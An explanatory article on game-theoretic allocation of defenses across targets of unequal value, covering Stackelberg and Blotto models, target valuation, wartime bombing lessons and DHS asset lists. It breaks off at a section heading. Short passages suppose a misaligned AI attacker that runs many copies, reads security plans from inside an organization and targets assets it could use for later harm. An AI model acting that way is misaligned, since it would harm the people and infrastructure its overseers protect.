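# Defending targets of unequal value, and which assets a misaligned AI would attack

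## The problem of defending targets of unequal value

Defenders rarely have the means to protect every target well. An airport has more entrances than police teams, and an airline network has more flights than armed marshals. Spreading effort evenly is a reasonable start if all targets are equally valuable. When some are worth far more than others, an even spread wastes effort on minor targets, while concentrating everything on the most valuable target leaves the second most valuable one open. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, treats this as a contest between a defender who divides limited means among targets and an attacker who chooses where to strike. The problem differs from preparing for natural disasters because an attacker can respond to stronger defenses at one target by choosing another.

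In most of the literature, the attacker is an army, a terrorist group or a cybercriminal. It could also be a misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The same defense calculations would apply, but the defender would know much less about the attacker's aims.

### The parts of the problem

Each target has a value, which is how much a successful attack on it would harm the defender or benefit the attacker. The two can differ. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that an attacker may also care about the expense of mounting the attack and the target's propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. When the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, the game is zero-sum. Zero-sum games are much easier to solve, but real security problems are seldom exactly zero-sum.

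Both sides have fixed budgets, which link their decisions across targets, because a patrol sent to one target can't guard another. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, show that if there were no budgets, and each side simply added up the values of the targets it won and paid separately for its effort at each, the contest would split into independent contests, one for each target. The value of winning several targets also need not be the sum of their individual values. For example, a terrorist group may need only one success to create a spectacular event, in which case the defender has to hold every target.

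A model also needs a rule for who wins at a target. Kovenock and Roberson compare two common ones. Under the first, the side that commits more force wins for certain; under the second, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total force there. If the defender commits 60 units to a target and the attacker commits 40, the defender is certain to win under the first rule and has a 60% chance under the second. A small difference in force can therefore decide who wins under the first rule, but it changes the odds only slightly under the second. Models in which the defender has guards or patrols often use a third, simpler rule, under which an attack fails if a guard is present and succeeds if none is.

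The defender and the attacker may choose at the same time, or the defender may commit first. An attacker who moves second may see the defenses perfectly, partly or not at all.

### Two targets and one guard

J. D. Williams's primer *The Compleat Strategyst*, which the American research institute RAND published in 1954, contains the smallest useful case. A defender has two installations, one worth 3 and the other worth 1, and can defend only one of them. The attacker can strike only one. The defender's loss depends on both choices:

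| | Attacker strikes the target worth 3 | Attacker strikes the target worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at the target worth 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at the target worth 1 | 3 | 0 |

If the guard always stands at the greater target, the attacker will attack the lesser one and the defender will lose 1, compared with 3 if the guard always stands at the lesser target. The defender can do better than either by choosing at random. A plan that picks among actions with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

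Let *c* be the coverage of the greater target, that is, the probability that the guard is there when the attack comes. An attacker who strikes the greater target then expects to gain 3 × (1 − *c*), and one who strikes the lesser target expects 1 × *c*. If one of these is larger, the attacker will take it, so the defender does best by making them equal:

3 × (1 − *c*) = *c*, which gives *c* = 3/4.

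Either strike now yields 3/4 on average, so randomizing has cut the defender's expected loss from 1 to 3/4.

The attacker faces the same problem in reverse. Let *a* be the probability of a strike on the greater target. The defender expects to lose 1 − *a* if the guard is at the greater target and 3*a* if the guard is at the lesser one. Setting these equal gives *a* = 1/4. The defender therefore guards the greater target three quarters of the time, and the attacker strikes it only one quarter of the time. These strategies are an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone.

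The attacker should favor the target worth less because the guard is usually at the other one. If the attacker went for the greater target half the time, the defender would guard it constantly, and the attacker would gain only 1/2 on average. Three quarters of the defender's expected loss (9/16 out of 12/16) falls on the lesser target, so frequent attacks on minor sites don't prove that the defender has guarded the wrong ones.

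This preference for the lesser target depends on what the defender can move. In another of Williams's examples, the defender can move the valuable object but not the protection. Two bombers fly together, one in a safer position, and only one carries the bomb. If a fighter attacks the bomb carrier, the carrier survives 80% of the time in the safer position and 60% of the time in the other. Both sides choose the safer position two times in three, and the bomb gets through about 87% of the time, compared with 80% if it always travelled in the safer position.

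### What the attacker may know

Williams points out that a defender using a mixed strategy must hide where the guard will be on each occasion, but can let the enemy learn the odds. An attacker who knows that the guard spends three quarters of the time at the greater target still gains 3/4 on average, whichever target he attacks. If he can see the guard, randomizing achieves nothing, because he strikes the other target and the defender loses at least 1.

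In a zero-sum game, the defender's strategy is the same whether the attacker learns the defender's odds first or both sides choose at once. Korzhyk and colleagues stress that in other games the two strategies can differ, and committing first can be an advantage. In their small abstract example, a player who publicly commits to an even mix of two moves earns 2.5 on average, compared with 1 when both players move simultaneously. Models in which the defender commits first are called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich Stackelberg, who studied a leading firm and a rival that reacts to it. These models also assume less about the attacker, who needs to know only the defender's odds. In the simultaneous game, he has to work out those odds from what the defender values, which is less plausible for a real attacker.

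Real attackers fall somewhere between the two. Some will not spend resources on surveillance, and undercover officers are hard to observe. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) models an attacker who sees the protection plan exactly, but warns that noisy observation or partial commitment can erase the practical difference between moving second and moving at the same time.

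One side may also know more than the other about the targets' values. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) models a contest in which the weaker side knows the exact values and the stronger side knows only their probabilities. With two targets, this knowledge always improved the weaker side's result, but never enough to put it ahead of the stronger side. With three targets and a looser budget rule, the weaker side could get ahead under some conditions.

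All of these calculations use averages, which can hide the risk of a ruinous loss. Williams compares a gamble that wins or loses 1 with a gamble that wins or loses 1,000. Both average zero, but a player whom the larger loss would ruin has good reason to avoid the second. He recommends changing the values to reflect what each outcome is worth to the player, and adds that the resulting game will probably no longer be zero-sum. A defender for whom one loss would be catastrophic should adjust the values in this way before calculating anything.

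### Five targets

The two-target case is too small to show every effect of unequal values, so the example from here on has five targets, worth 100, 60, 40, 20 and 10. The units do not matter, because multiplying every value by the same number leaves the best odds unchanged.

Suppose again that the defender has one guard, that the attacker makes one strike, and that he knows the odds but not where the guard is that day. Three simple rules give these results:

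| Rule for the guard | Attacker's best strike | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the target worth 100 | The target worth 60 | 60 |
| Equal time at all five | The target worth 100 | 80 |
| Time in proportion to value | The target worth 100 | 56.5 |

Guarding targets in proportion to their value was exactly right for two targets worth 3 and 1, which got 3/4 and 1/4 of the guard's time, but with five targets it barely beats leaving the guard in one place. The guard spends 10/23 of the time at the top target, so an attacker there can still expect to gain 56.5. Time spent guarding the targets worth 10, 20 and 40 is wasted, because an attacker who can expect 56.5 elsewhere would not strike them even if they were unguarded. Better plans set a cut-off value and leave targets below it undefended.

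### A short history

The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced a game of this family in 1921, as one of the first problems of modern game theory. Two players divide fixed forces among several contests without seeing each other's division, and the larger force wins each contest. The game later became known as Colonel Blotto. *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), a RAND memorandum for the US Air Force, describes the colonel and his enemy fighting over hills of different value.

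RAND also worked on defense itself. Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg (1949), in *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, assumed that each side knows the other's capacities but not its choice of strategy. Dantzig (1952), in *Algorithm for computing optimum distribution of local defense*, instead assumed that the enemy discovers where the defense units are and then distributes his own units to do the most total damage.

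After the attacks of September 2001, researchers applied the same mathematics to counterterrorism. Los Angeles International Airport adopted a program based on a Stackelberg game to place its road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals used a similar one to assign marshals to flights. *A Review of Attacker–Defender Games and Cyber Security* (Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang, 2024) highlights work by the risk analyst Vicki Bier on a defender who does not know the attacker's preferences. She found that it can be best to leave some targets undefended, and that the defender prefers to make its allocation public. The literature is now large. *A review of attacker-defender games* (Hunt and Zhuang, 2024) covers 127 journal articles from the previous 15 years.

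### Choosing a model

Most of the disagreement among these models comes down to three choices about the situation.

The defender's problem depends on whether the attacker strikes one target or many. Against a single strike, the defender needs to worry only about the target that remains most attractive once defenses are in place. Against many strikes, the losses add up. With no defense, the defender of the five targets loses 100 to an attacker with one strike and 230 to an attacker with five. Korzhyk and colleagues found that once an attacker could hit several targets, the defender's best public commitment was often no longer an equilibrium strategy for the simultaneous game, so the defender could no longer ignore what the attacker sees of the defense.

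The next choice is how much of the defense the attacker can see. An attacker can see walls and fences, may learn only the odds that a patrol will be at a given site, and learns nothing about a secret deployment. The last choice is whether forces can be divided. Money can be split among five sites in any proportion, but a guard or a dog team can be in only one place at a time, so a defender with too few of them has to choose at random which sites they guard.

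| Targets struck | What the attacker sees | Defender's forces | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The defenses themselves | Divisible | A budget divided against the best remaining target |
| One | The odds, but not the day's draw | Indivisible | A security game, in which guards cover targets at random |
| Many | The size of the forces, but not their placement | Divisible | A Colonel Blotto game, or a General Lotto game, in which each budget must hold only on average |

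Other combinations occur. Dantzig's enemy, for instance, strikes many targets and sees everything.

A misaligned AI would be hard to place in this table. Software can run as many copies, so it might attack many places at once. If the AI already worked inside the defender's organization, it might have read the security plans. Either possibility would change the right allocation of defenses, but neither is certain.

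It is even harder to estimate how much the attacker values each target. A terrorist group usually has declared enemies and a history of past targets, which give a defender some idea of what it wants. A misaligned AI might have neither, and its ranking of targets could differ sharply from the defender's. Losing a data center would be costly for its owner, but an AI that needed the computers might prefer to keep it running. A power grid failure could harm millions of people but also cut off the AI's own electricity. An asset that its owner considers minor might be worth a great deal to an AI that could use it to do something worse later. A defender who protects assets strictly by its own ranking could therefore leave unprotected the one the AI would attack first.

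## Setting a value on each target

The values of the five targets in the example were given, but a real defender has to estimate them. The models take these values as given, so they can't correct a bad estimate. Each value should be the loss if an attack on that target succeeds. It should not include how likely an attack is, because the models already predict the attacker's choice. Official risk scores often mix the two. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, describe a standard terrorism analysis, adopted by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), that combines threat, vulnerability and consequences. Only the consequences belong in the target value, because entering the whole score would count the threat twice.

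### What goes into the number

The direct loss (casualties, buildings, equipment) is usually the easiest part to estimate. Much of the harm may come later, while the target's service is missing, and a rough formula for the total is:

target value = direct loss + (days to restore − days covered by stocks) × daily output that nothing can replace × harm per missing unit

If stocks outlast the repairs, the bracket is zero.

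Suppose two plants each make 100 units a day, each missing unit does 1 point of harm, and direct losses are small enough to ignore. The first plant takes 40 days to rebuild, but its customers hold 30 days of stock, so losing it does 10 × 100 = 1,000 points of harm. The second takes 20 days to rebuild, but its customers hold no stock, so losing it does 20 × 100 = 2,000 points of harm. The second plant is therefore twice as valuable, even though it is quicker to rebuild. If its customers then find substitutes for 80 of the 100 daily units, its value drops to 20 × 20 = 400, and the first plant becomes the more valuable one.

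The harm per missing unit has to include losses passed on to other systems. A power failure stops water pumps, and a failed bank can bring down others. These knock-on losses are the hardest part to estimate, and the people who run a system may overstate them. In 1942, analysts for the US Army Air Forces asked American railway experts how much rail capacity the country could lose and still supply its armies. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the experts said the railways were already strained and any cut would be serious. After further study, the analysts estimated that the country could lose almost a third of its capacity without harming the war effort. The experts had described what the railways were carrying, which was much more than the armies needed.

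A target's value also depends on the time frame. RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952) suggests separate target lists for separate purposes, such as slowing an enemy's advance or wearing down its industry in a long war. Likewise, a factory with six months of its output in stock hardly matters to a defender who has to get through the next month.

Stocks and substitutes lower a target's value, so buying them is a form of defense. In the five-target example, an attacker who learns that the guard is always at the top target strikes the target worth 60. If spare equipment cuts that target's value to 30, he does best to strike the target worth 40 instead, and the defender's loss falls by a third without any new guard.

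### When values do not add up

The formula treats each target separately, which can cause serious errors when targets depend on each other. Suppose two electrical substations serve a town. Each costs 1 to repair, and a blackout costs 18. In one layout, either substation can carry the whole load, so a blackout occurs only if both fail. In the other, power must pass through both, so losing either one causes a blackout. A guard at a substation always stops an attack there.

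| | Each backs up the other | Power passes through both |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if one fails | 1 | 19 |
| Loss if both fail | 20 | 20 |
| Sum of the two single losses | 2 | 38 |
| Saved by the first guard, if the attacker strikes both | 19 | 1 |
| Saved by the second guard, if the attacker strikes both | 1 | 19 |

An asset list with one value per substation would value the pair at 2 in the first layout and 38 in the second, but the loss if both go down is 20 in either layout. The mistake also affects decisions about guards. One guard prevents nearly all of the loss when the substations back each other up, so a second adds little. But when power passes through both, a single guard is almost useless, and the defender should pay for two or none.

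Shubik and Weber, in *Systems Defense Games*, deal with this by giving a value to every combination of targets. They had in mind telephone networks, early-warning systems and power grids, which can often lose a few parts and keep working but fail beyond some critical number. Their function *v*(*S*) is the worth of the system when the defender holds only the targets in the set *S*. For the substations that back each other up, *v* is 0 with neither, 19 with one and 20 with both. If the defender keeps target *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected worth of what survives is:

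sum over every set *S* of: *v*(*S*) × (product of *p*ᵢ for targets in *S*) × (product of 1 − *p*ᵢ for the rest)

When the worth of every set is just the sum of its members' values, this becomes an ordinary Colonel Blotto game.

The worked example has three missile sites. Any two surviving sites make an adequate system, and one alone is worthless. Sites 1 and 2 together are worth 1, sites 1 and 3 are worth 2, sites 2 and 3 are worth 3, and all three are worth 4. A site's importance is the average value it adds to whichever other sites survive. If the two sides have equal forces and the sites are equally defensible, each of the other two sites survives half the time, which gives four equally likely cases. Site 1 adds 0 when both others are gone, 1 when only site 2 survives, 2 when only site 3 survives, and 1 when both do, for an average of 1. The same calculation gives 1.5 for site 2 and 2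 for site 3. Attacker and defender should then both split their forces across sites 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9.

Simpler methods don't give this answer. Valuing each site by what it is worth alone gives zero for all three. Valuing each by what the full system would lose without it gives values of 1, 2 and 3, so half the forces would go to site 3 and only a sixth to site 1.

Shubik and Weber also consider how the defender should divide extra money for strengthening the sites. The first money should go to site 3, which adds the most on average, but as the budget grows without limit, the three sites' shares of it become nearly equal.

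Shubik and Weber's averaging rule holds only when a small difference in force at a site barely changes the odds there. It fails for a guard who always stops an attack. For example, in both substation layouts each substation adds 19 in one case and 1 in the other, so its average is 10, yet the two layouts need quite different defenses.

Twenty targets also have more than a million possible sets, too many for anyone to estimate a value for each. *Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) notes that most work on security games assumes a set is worth the sum of its targets' values, partly because this makes the games quick to solve. Without that assumption, the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast for every case as the number of targets grows. The paper proves that every game without that assumption has exactly one nearest game in which the values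 do add up, which a defender could use as an approximation. A cruder approach is to treat each closely linked group as one target and record how many of its parts must fail before the service stops.

### Ball bearings and oil

The Allied bombing of Germany in the Second World War tested the idea that an economy has a few key targets whose loss would cripple it. In December 1942 the US Army Air Forces set up a Committee of Operations Analysts to find them. Its members included a banker, a historian and several intelligence officers, but no specialist in industrial engineering. The committee asked sensible questions about stocks, substitutes, how long each plant would take to replace, and how long its loss would take to affect the front line.

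The committee ranked ball bearings second, after the aircraft industry. All high-speed machinery needed them, and plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of the Axis supply. The committee believed that users had not stockpiled bearings and could not practicably do so, and it expected an attack to have effects within a month. It also assumed that German industry worked much like American industry. The British Air Ministry had been more cautious in 1939, when it warned that many different factories could often start making an essential product.

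American bombers attacked the bearing factories at Schweinfurt on August 17 and October 14, 1943. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which examined German records after the war, found that September output there had fallen to 35% of its level before the raids, but it found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production. The Germans had substantial stocks, redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and dispersed the industry. The bombs had also damaged machine tools much less than the buildings around them. By the autumn of 1944, production was back to its old level.

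The economist Mancur Olson explained the result in 1962 as a case of substitution. According to a VoxEU column by the economic historian Mark Harrison, Olson argued that planners had confused essential goods with essential uses. Many German machines had ball bearings where plain ones would have done. When supplies fell, the Germans stopped using ball bearings in these machines first and kept the rest for machines that could not run without them. The planners had ruled this out by assuming that every product needs a fixed quantity of each input. Olson later made the same argument about food in Britain, where imports halved by 1942 but the calories eaten per person hardly changed.

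*Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (Harrison, 2020) describes a postwar British survey that supports Olson's view. The survey team compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had escaped almost untouched. Between April 1943 and June 1944, total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7% short of the others, but war production fell only 6% short because the Germans had pushed much of the loss onto civilians.

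The bearing raids still don't prove that key targets don't exist, because the Americans stayed away from Schweinfurt for four months after losing 62 of 228 bombers in the October raid, which gave the Germans time to adapt. The Allies did keep returning to Germany's synthetic oil plants, and output fell from 316,000 tons a month when that campaign opened in May 1944 to only 17,000 tons in September, after the heavier raids that followed the Normandy landings. The largest plant, Leuna, restarted repeatedly, once within two days, but the Allies attacked it 22 times and it averaged only 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. The plants were too large and complex to disperse easily, and fuel stocks were nearly gone within six months. Olson himself treated oil as a case in which substitution had reached its limit.

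The committee had ranked oil only third because it thought Germany had enough idle refineries to limit the loss. It also missed how much else depended on the oil plants. When the plants stopped, monthly output of synthetic nitrogen, which Germany needed for explosives, fell from about 75,000 tons to about 20,000.

The committee left electric power off its list of priorities. It reasoned that few industries depended on any one power station, because a network pooled the output of many. The Strategic Bombing Survey later judged that power was so short that any loss would have cut war production directly. The Allies never tested this with a systematic attack, but the Survey's reasoning is sound. A backup only helps if it has spare capacity, so two substations that could once cover for each other can no longer do so when the town's demand grows beyond what one of them can supply.

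The finding of "no measurable effect" also needs care. Harrison points out that nobody has modelled the whole German economy to show what output would have been without a particular raid. German war production more than tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, so the growth could easily have hidden a real loss. Adapting also took a lot of resources. Harrison and Voth (2025) report in *War of attrition* that Germany relocated 4,100 factories over the year to November 1944, which took more than 70% of its available construction materials. Broadberry and Harrison, in *Do economic warfare and sanctions work?*, find that countermeasures across three centuries of economic warfare likewise blunted attacks but were expensive for the target country. A target with good substitutes therefore still has a value of at least the cost of switching to them.

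### Government lists and grant formulas

In 2003 DHS began listing the assets whose loss would hurt the United States most. The first list had 160 entries. Congress pressed for a ranking, and the department expanded the list to 1,849 entries, then merged it with data from state and local governments. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) counted 77,069 assets by January 2006. They included 178 nuclear power plants, but also 1,305 casinos, 234 retail stores and 127 gas stations. The inspector general concluded that the database did not accurately represent the nation's critical infrastructure. It contained many assets of no obvious importance and possibly too few in essential areas.

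The department replied that its critics had misunderstood the database, which was an inventory from which it would draw lists of critical assets. It had already drawn up one such list, of about 600 assets. Moteff (2007), in *Critical Infrastructure*, a report for the US Congress, takes this defense seriously because most risk management starts with an inventory. But he notes that the project began as a ranked list, and that the database was incomplete even as an inventory. Completing it would have meant adding every minor asset in the country, and checking them might have cost more than the rest of the work, for an uncertain benefit.

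The department said that the database did not drive its funding decisions, but Congress had distorted those decisions in another way. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a formula that guaranteed every state 0.75% of the money for state terrorism preparedness, so about 40% of the total was divided equally, regardless of a state's size or risk. A separate program was supposed to direct money to the largest and most threatened cities, but its list grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. An official in a rural county of Washington State complained that the county had received equipment that it would not use and that Seattle needed.

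Shan and Zhuang's figures for 47 urban areas show that city grants in 2004 were far out of proportion to the risk. New York City accounted for $413 million of the $789 million in expected property losses from terrorism (52%) but received $47 million of the $675 million in grants (7%). Fresno, California, had expected losses of about $0.2 million and received $7.1 million, roughly 300 times as much per dollar of expected loss as New York. These figures leave out deaths and include a guess at how likely an attack on each city was. A strictly proportional split would not have been ideal either, as the five targets showed, but neither point comes close to explaining a gap of that size.

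There are arguments for spending something on every target. Bier mentions "efficient pork", in which small grants to every state buy political support for more urgent spending. Shan and Zhuang add that an irrational attacker might strike a minor target. But Bier warns that spending too much on minor targets can waste money and, if it makes them less attractive, may also push an attacker toward places where he would do more damage.

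DHS has used a risk-based method to guide its grants since 2006, though the US Government Accountability Office found in 2008 that DHS's measures of risk were still limited.

### How to spot a bad list

A defender can find some of these faults without learning anything new about the targets. One sign of a fault is that the entries follow political boundaries. Indiana had more than 8,000 assets in the national database, more than Texas, California or New York, and North Dakota had more banking and finance centers than New York. Those counts reflected how each state filled in the form more than what it contained. They also depended on how a state divided up its systems. California entered the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system as one asset, while New York City's subway appeared as 739 separate stations. A defender can test for this by merging all the entries that belong to one system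 and checking whether the ranking changes.

Another sign is that the criteria measure only size. When DHS asked the states for nationally significant assets in 2004, its thresholds included refineries that could process more than 225,000 barrels a day. That threshold includes a large refinery even if there is idle capacity next door, but excludes a smaller one that is a region's only source of fuel. For each entry near the top of a list, somebody should be able to say how long the service would be missing and what would replace it in the meantime. If the replacement is another asset, they should also be able to say what would happen if both failed.

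The last check is the size of the top class. The database marked 11,018 assets as nationally significant, about 18 times as many as were on the department's own list of critical assets, and left the significance of another 33,419 undetermined. If the top class is much larger than the budget can protect, the classification doesn't determine which assets to guard. The easiest response is to protect everything in the class equally, which was the worst of the three simple rules in the example with five targets.

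## Dividing a budget when the attacker strikes the best remaining target

Suppose the defender has valued every target and can divide a budget among them in any proportion. The attacker sees the finished defenses and makes one strike where he expects to gain most. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), by the political scientist Robert Powell, gives a method for finding the best allocation when protecting one target does nothing for the others. His *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) proves that the answer stays simple even when the two sides value the targets differently.

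### Leveling the targets

The defender starts with the target that has the highest expected loss if attacked, and spends on it until that loss falls to the next target's. It then spends on both, keeping their expected losses equal, until they fall to the third's, and continues this way until the money runs out. Several targets then share the highest expected loss. These targets form the attack set, and the loss they share is the cut-off. Targets worth less than the cut-off get no defense.

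No other allocation has a smaller worst loss. To get the worst loss below the cut-off, the defender would have to spend more on every target in the attack set, but the budget is already spent. Moving money from one of these targets to another makes the first more attractive to the attacker, who then strikes it.

To put numbers on this, suppose that spending *x* on a target leaves an attack there with a success probability of e^(−*x*). The first 0.69 units of money then halve the attacker's chances, and the next 0.69 halve them again. A target worth *v* has an expected loss of *v* × e^(−*x*), so bringing it down to a level *L* costs ln(*v*/*L*). If the top *k* targets share a budget *B*, adding up these costs gives

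*L* = (*v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ)^(1/*k*) × e^(−*B*/*k*).

The right *k* is the one that puts *L* below the last defended target's value but not below the value of the best undefended one. With the five targets worth 100, 60, 40, 20 and 10 and a budget of 2, defending two targets would bring them down to 28.5, which leaves the target worth 40 as the best strike. Defending four would call for a level of 28.4, which makes no sense for a target worth only 20. Three is right:

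| Target value | Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss if struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.14 | 32% | 31.9 |
| 60 | 0.63 | 53% | 31.9 |
| 40 | 0.23 | 80% | 31.9 |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 10 |

Simpler rules do worse. Dividing the budget equally gives a worst loss of 67.0, because two fifths of the money goes to targets the attacker would ignore anyway. Spending everything on the top target leaves the one worth 60 undefended, so the attacker strikes that instead. Dividing the budget in proportion to value comes closest, with a worst loss of 41.9, but that is still almost a third more than the minimum the defender could achieve.

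How much leveling reduces the loss depends on how unequal the targets are. Here it cuts the loss by 52% compared with equal shares, but it would make no difference if all five targets were identical. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) describes software for problems in which one side plans against the other's best reply. On a randomly generated security game, the software's allocation cut the expected loss by about 80% compared with uniform coverage. Because this is one random case, it is weak evidence of how much a real defender could reduce losses.

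### Why the defender need not randomize

Unlike a single guard, a budget can be split among several targets, so the defender of the five targets gains nothing by choosing an allocation at random. If the attacker sees which allocation was chosen, he can strike the target where the loss is greatest. No allocation has a worst loss below 31.9, so the average loss can't be below 31.9 either.

Allocating the budget at random and hiding the result from the attacker doesn't help under this success curve. If a target gets 2 units half the time and nothing the other half, 57% of attacks on it succeed, compared with only 37% if it always gets 1 unit. Returns diminish, so adding a second unit protects the target less than removing the first exposes it.

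Powell contrasts this with Blotto games in which both sides move at once. Many of those games have only very complicated mixed-strategy equilibria. The defender can also safely reveal the leveled plan, because it is designed for an attacker who has seen it.

### When the two sides' values differ

If the attacker and the defender value the targets differently, the defender should equalize the attacker's gains across targets, rather than its own losses. Powell shows that the defender does best by making the attacker's best option as poor as possible, as it would in a zero-sum game. Several targets are then equally good for the attacker, and in equilibrium he strikes the one that hurts the defender least.

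That last part favors the defender, and the defender can enforce it by taking a tiny amount of money away from the target it would rather lose, which makes that target strictly the best one to strike.

Suppose the attacker still values the five targets at 100, 60, 40, 20 and 10, but losing them would cost the defender 100, 40, 70, 20 and 10. The defender's spending stays as in the table above. The attacker's expected gain is 31.9 at each of the first three targets, while the defender's expected losses there are 31.9, 21.3 and 55.8. The attacker strikes the second target, for an expected loss of 21.3. If the defender had equalized its own expected losses instead, it would have spent only 0.17 on the second target. The attacker would have struck there with much better odds, and the defender's expected loss would have been 33.6.

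No plan can bring the defender's loss below 21.3, even one that tries to steer the attacker to a harmless target and protect it well at the same time. Every allocation leaves at least one target where the attacker can gain 31.9 or more, and he won't attack a target that offers less. Targets worth 20 and 10 to him can't offer that much, so he strikes one of the top three, and his attack succeeds at least as often as it would under the leveled plan.

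Under this rule, a target worth 500 to the defender but only 20 to the attacker gets no money. This is correct if the defender knows what the attacker wants but reckless if the defender is guessing, so uncertainty about the attacker's values changes the allocation.

### How the cut-off falls as the budget grows

| Budget | Targets defended | Cut-off | Top target's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
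| 0.5 | 1 | 60.7 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 47.0 | 76% |
| 2 | 3 | 31.9 | 57% |
| 4 | 4 | 17.2 | 44% |
| 8 | 5 | 6.9 | 33% |

Each target starts to get money when the cut-off falls to its value. For the targets worth 60, 40, 20 and 10, this happens at budgets of 0.51, 1.32, 3.40 and 6.17. Cutting the worst loss by a tenth costs more as more targets need defending, rising from 0.11 with one target to 0.32 with three and 0.53 with five.

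Defenders with smaller budgets should therefore concentrate their spending more. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* also finds, in a model where the attacker divides a budget too, that a defender with a smaller budget should put a larger proportion of it into the most valuable target.

As the number of defended sites grows, a general measure that protects all of them also becomes more attractive. Powell extends his model to border defense, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. In the five-target example, a unit spent on three sites together lowers their shared loss only a third as fast as it would lower the loss at one site alone. A general measure is then the better buy if it is more than a third as effective per unit as site protection. If it is 40% as effective, the defender should spend 1.32 on the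 top two sites, which lowers their losses to the third site's level, and put the remaining 0.68 into the general measure. The worst loss is then 30.5 instead of 31.9, and the third site no longer needs its own protection.

The models so far assume that the attacker always attacks. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (Wu and Amin, 2018) lets the attacker choose not to, and includes the costs of both attack and defense. It calls a facility vulnerable if the damage from losing it exceeds the cost of attacking it. A defender who moves first can prevent any attack by protecting every vulnerable facility up to a certain threshold, but if it leaves at least one below the threshold, an attack is certain.

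The same all-or-nothing effect appears with the five targets. If an attack costs the attacker 20, he still strikes when the defender's budget is 3.3, because he can expect to gain 20.7. Just above 3.40, no target is worth attacking, and the defender's expected loss drops from about 20 to zero. A defender close to that point gets far more from the last bit of money than from any earlier bit. Full deterrence also requires the attacker to see the defenses. When both sides choose at the same time in Wu and Amin's model, there is always some chance of an attack on a vulnerable facility.

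Extra defense may not deter an attacker who can choose how hard to try. In the model in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007), it may discourage him by making an attack less profitable, or it may lead him to put in more effort to make up for his lower chance of success.

### Where protection works better at some targets than others

Spending where protection is most effective can be exactly wrong against an attacker who picks the best remaining target. Suppose the target worth 100 becomes harder to protect, and the same reduction in the attacker's chances takes twice as much money as before. Leveling then gives it 1.67 of the 2 units instead of 1.14, because the attacker would strike it if it got less. The target worth 60 gets the other 0.33, the target worth 40 gets nothing, and the worst loss rises to 43.3.

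*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares protection against accidents with protection against an attacker, assuming that each unit of money always removes the same amount of loss at a given site. The defender should concentrate money where it reduces loss the most when the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the loss at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an attacker. Neither approach matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally.

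For example, a defender has 7 units of money to protect two sites with possible losses of 100 and 60. Each unit removes 10 points of loss at the first site or 20 at the second. If accidents are equally likely at both, the defender should spend 3 units to make the second site completely safe and 4 on the first, leaving losses of 60 at the first and 0 at the second. Against an attacker, it should spend 6 on the first and 1 on the second, leaving 40 at each. The accident plan leaves a smaller total (60 compared with 80), but an attacker would strike the first site and cause a loss of 60 instead of 40.

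The contrast depends on how protection responds to spending. With the e^(−*x*) curve and accidents equally likely at every target, the best division of the budget is the same for accidents as for an attacker, because a little extra money always reduces loss most where the remaining loss is largest.

A recent paper gives the leveled allocation as a formula for cases where the defender provides coverage instead of spending money. Let *r*ᵢ be the attacker's gain at target *i* without protection, and *s*ᵢ the amount that full coverage would take off that gain. According to Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game*, one unit of coverage makes all targets equally attractive when

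coverage of target *i* = (*r*ᵢ − *L*)/*s*ᵢ, where *L* = (sum of all *r*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ − 1)/(sum of all 1/*s*ᵢ).

In the paper's example, seven of eight assets are worth 5 to the attacker and one is worth 4. Full coverage would reduce his gain at each of the seven by between 3 and 42 points, depending on the asset. Although the seven are equally valuable to him, those where coverage reduces his gain least need the most coverage, so their shares range from a third of the coverage down to 1/42. The eighth asset gets none, and the attacker can expect a gain of 4 wherever he strikes.

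When coverage always hurts the attacker, the formula works only if *L* is no higher than the value of the least valuable target. For the five targets, with *s*ᵢ equal to *r*ᵢ, it gives *L* = 19.8 and therefore a negative coverage for the target worth 10. The defender has to drop that target and recalculate, and so still has to find the cut-off.

Iqbal and colleagues also show that leveling can fail when the attacker can return. An attacker who destroys an asset can't gain from attacking it again later. If that future gain is large enough, protecting the asset makes an immediate strike on it more attractive, because the asset will probably survive to be attacked again. Extra protection then does harm, so the defender may do best to leave part of its budget unspent. In their example with three assets and two rounds, giving slightly more weight to the second round can make the defender suddenly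 abandon the asset it had protected most heavily.

### Attacks of unknown size

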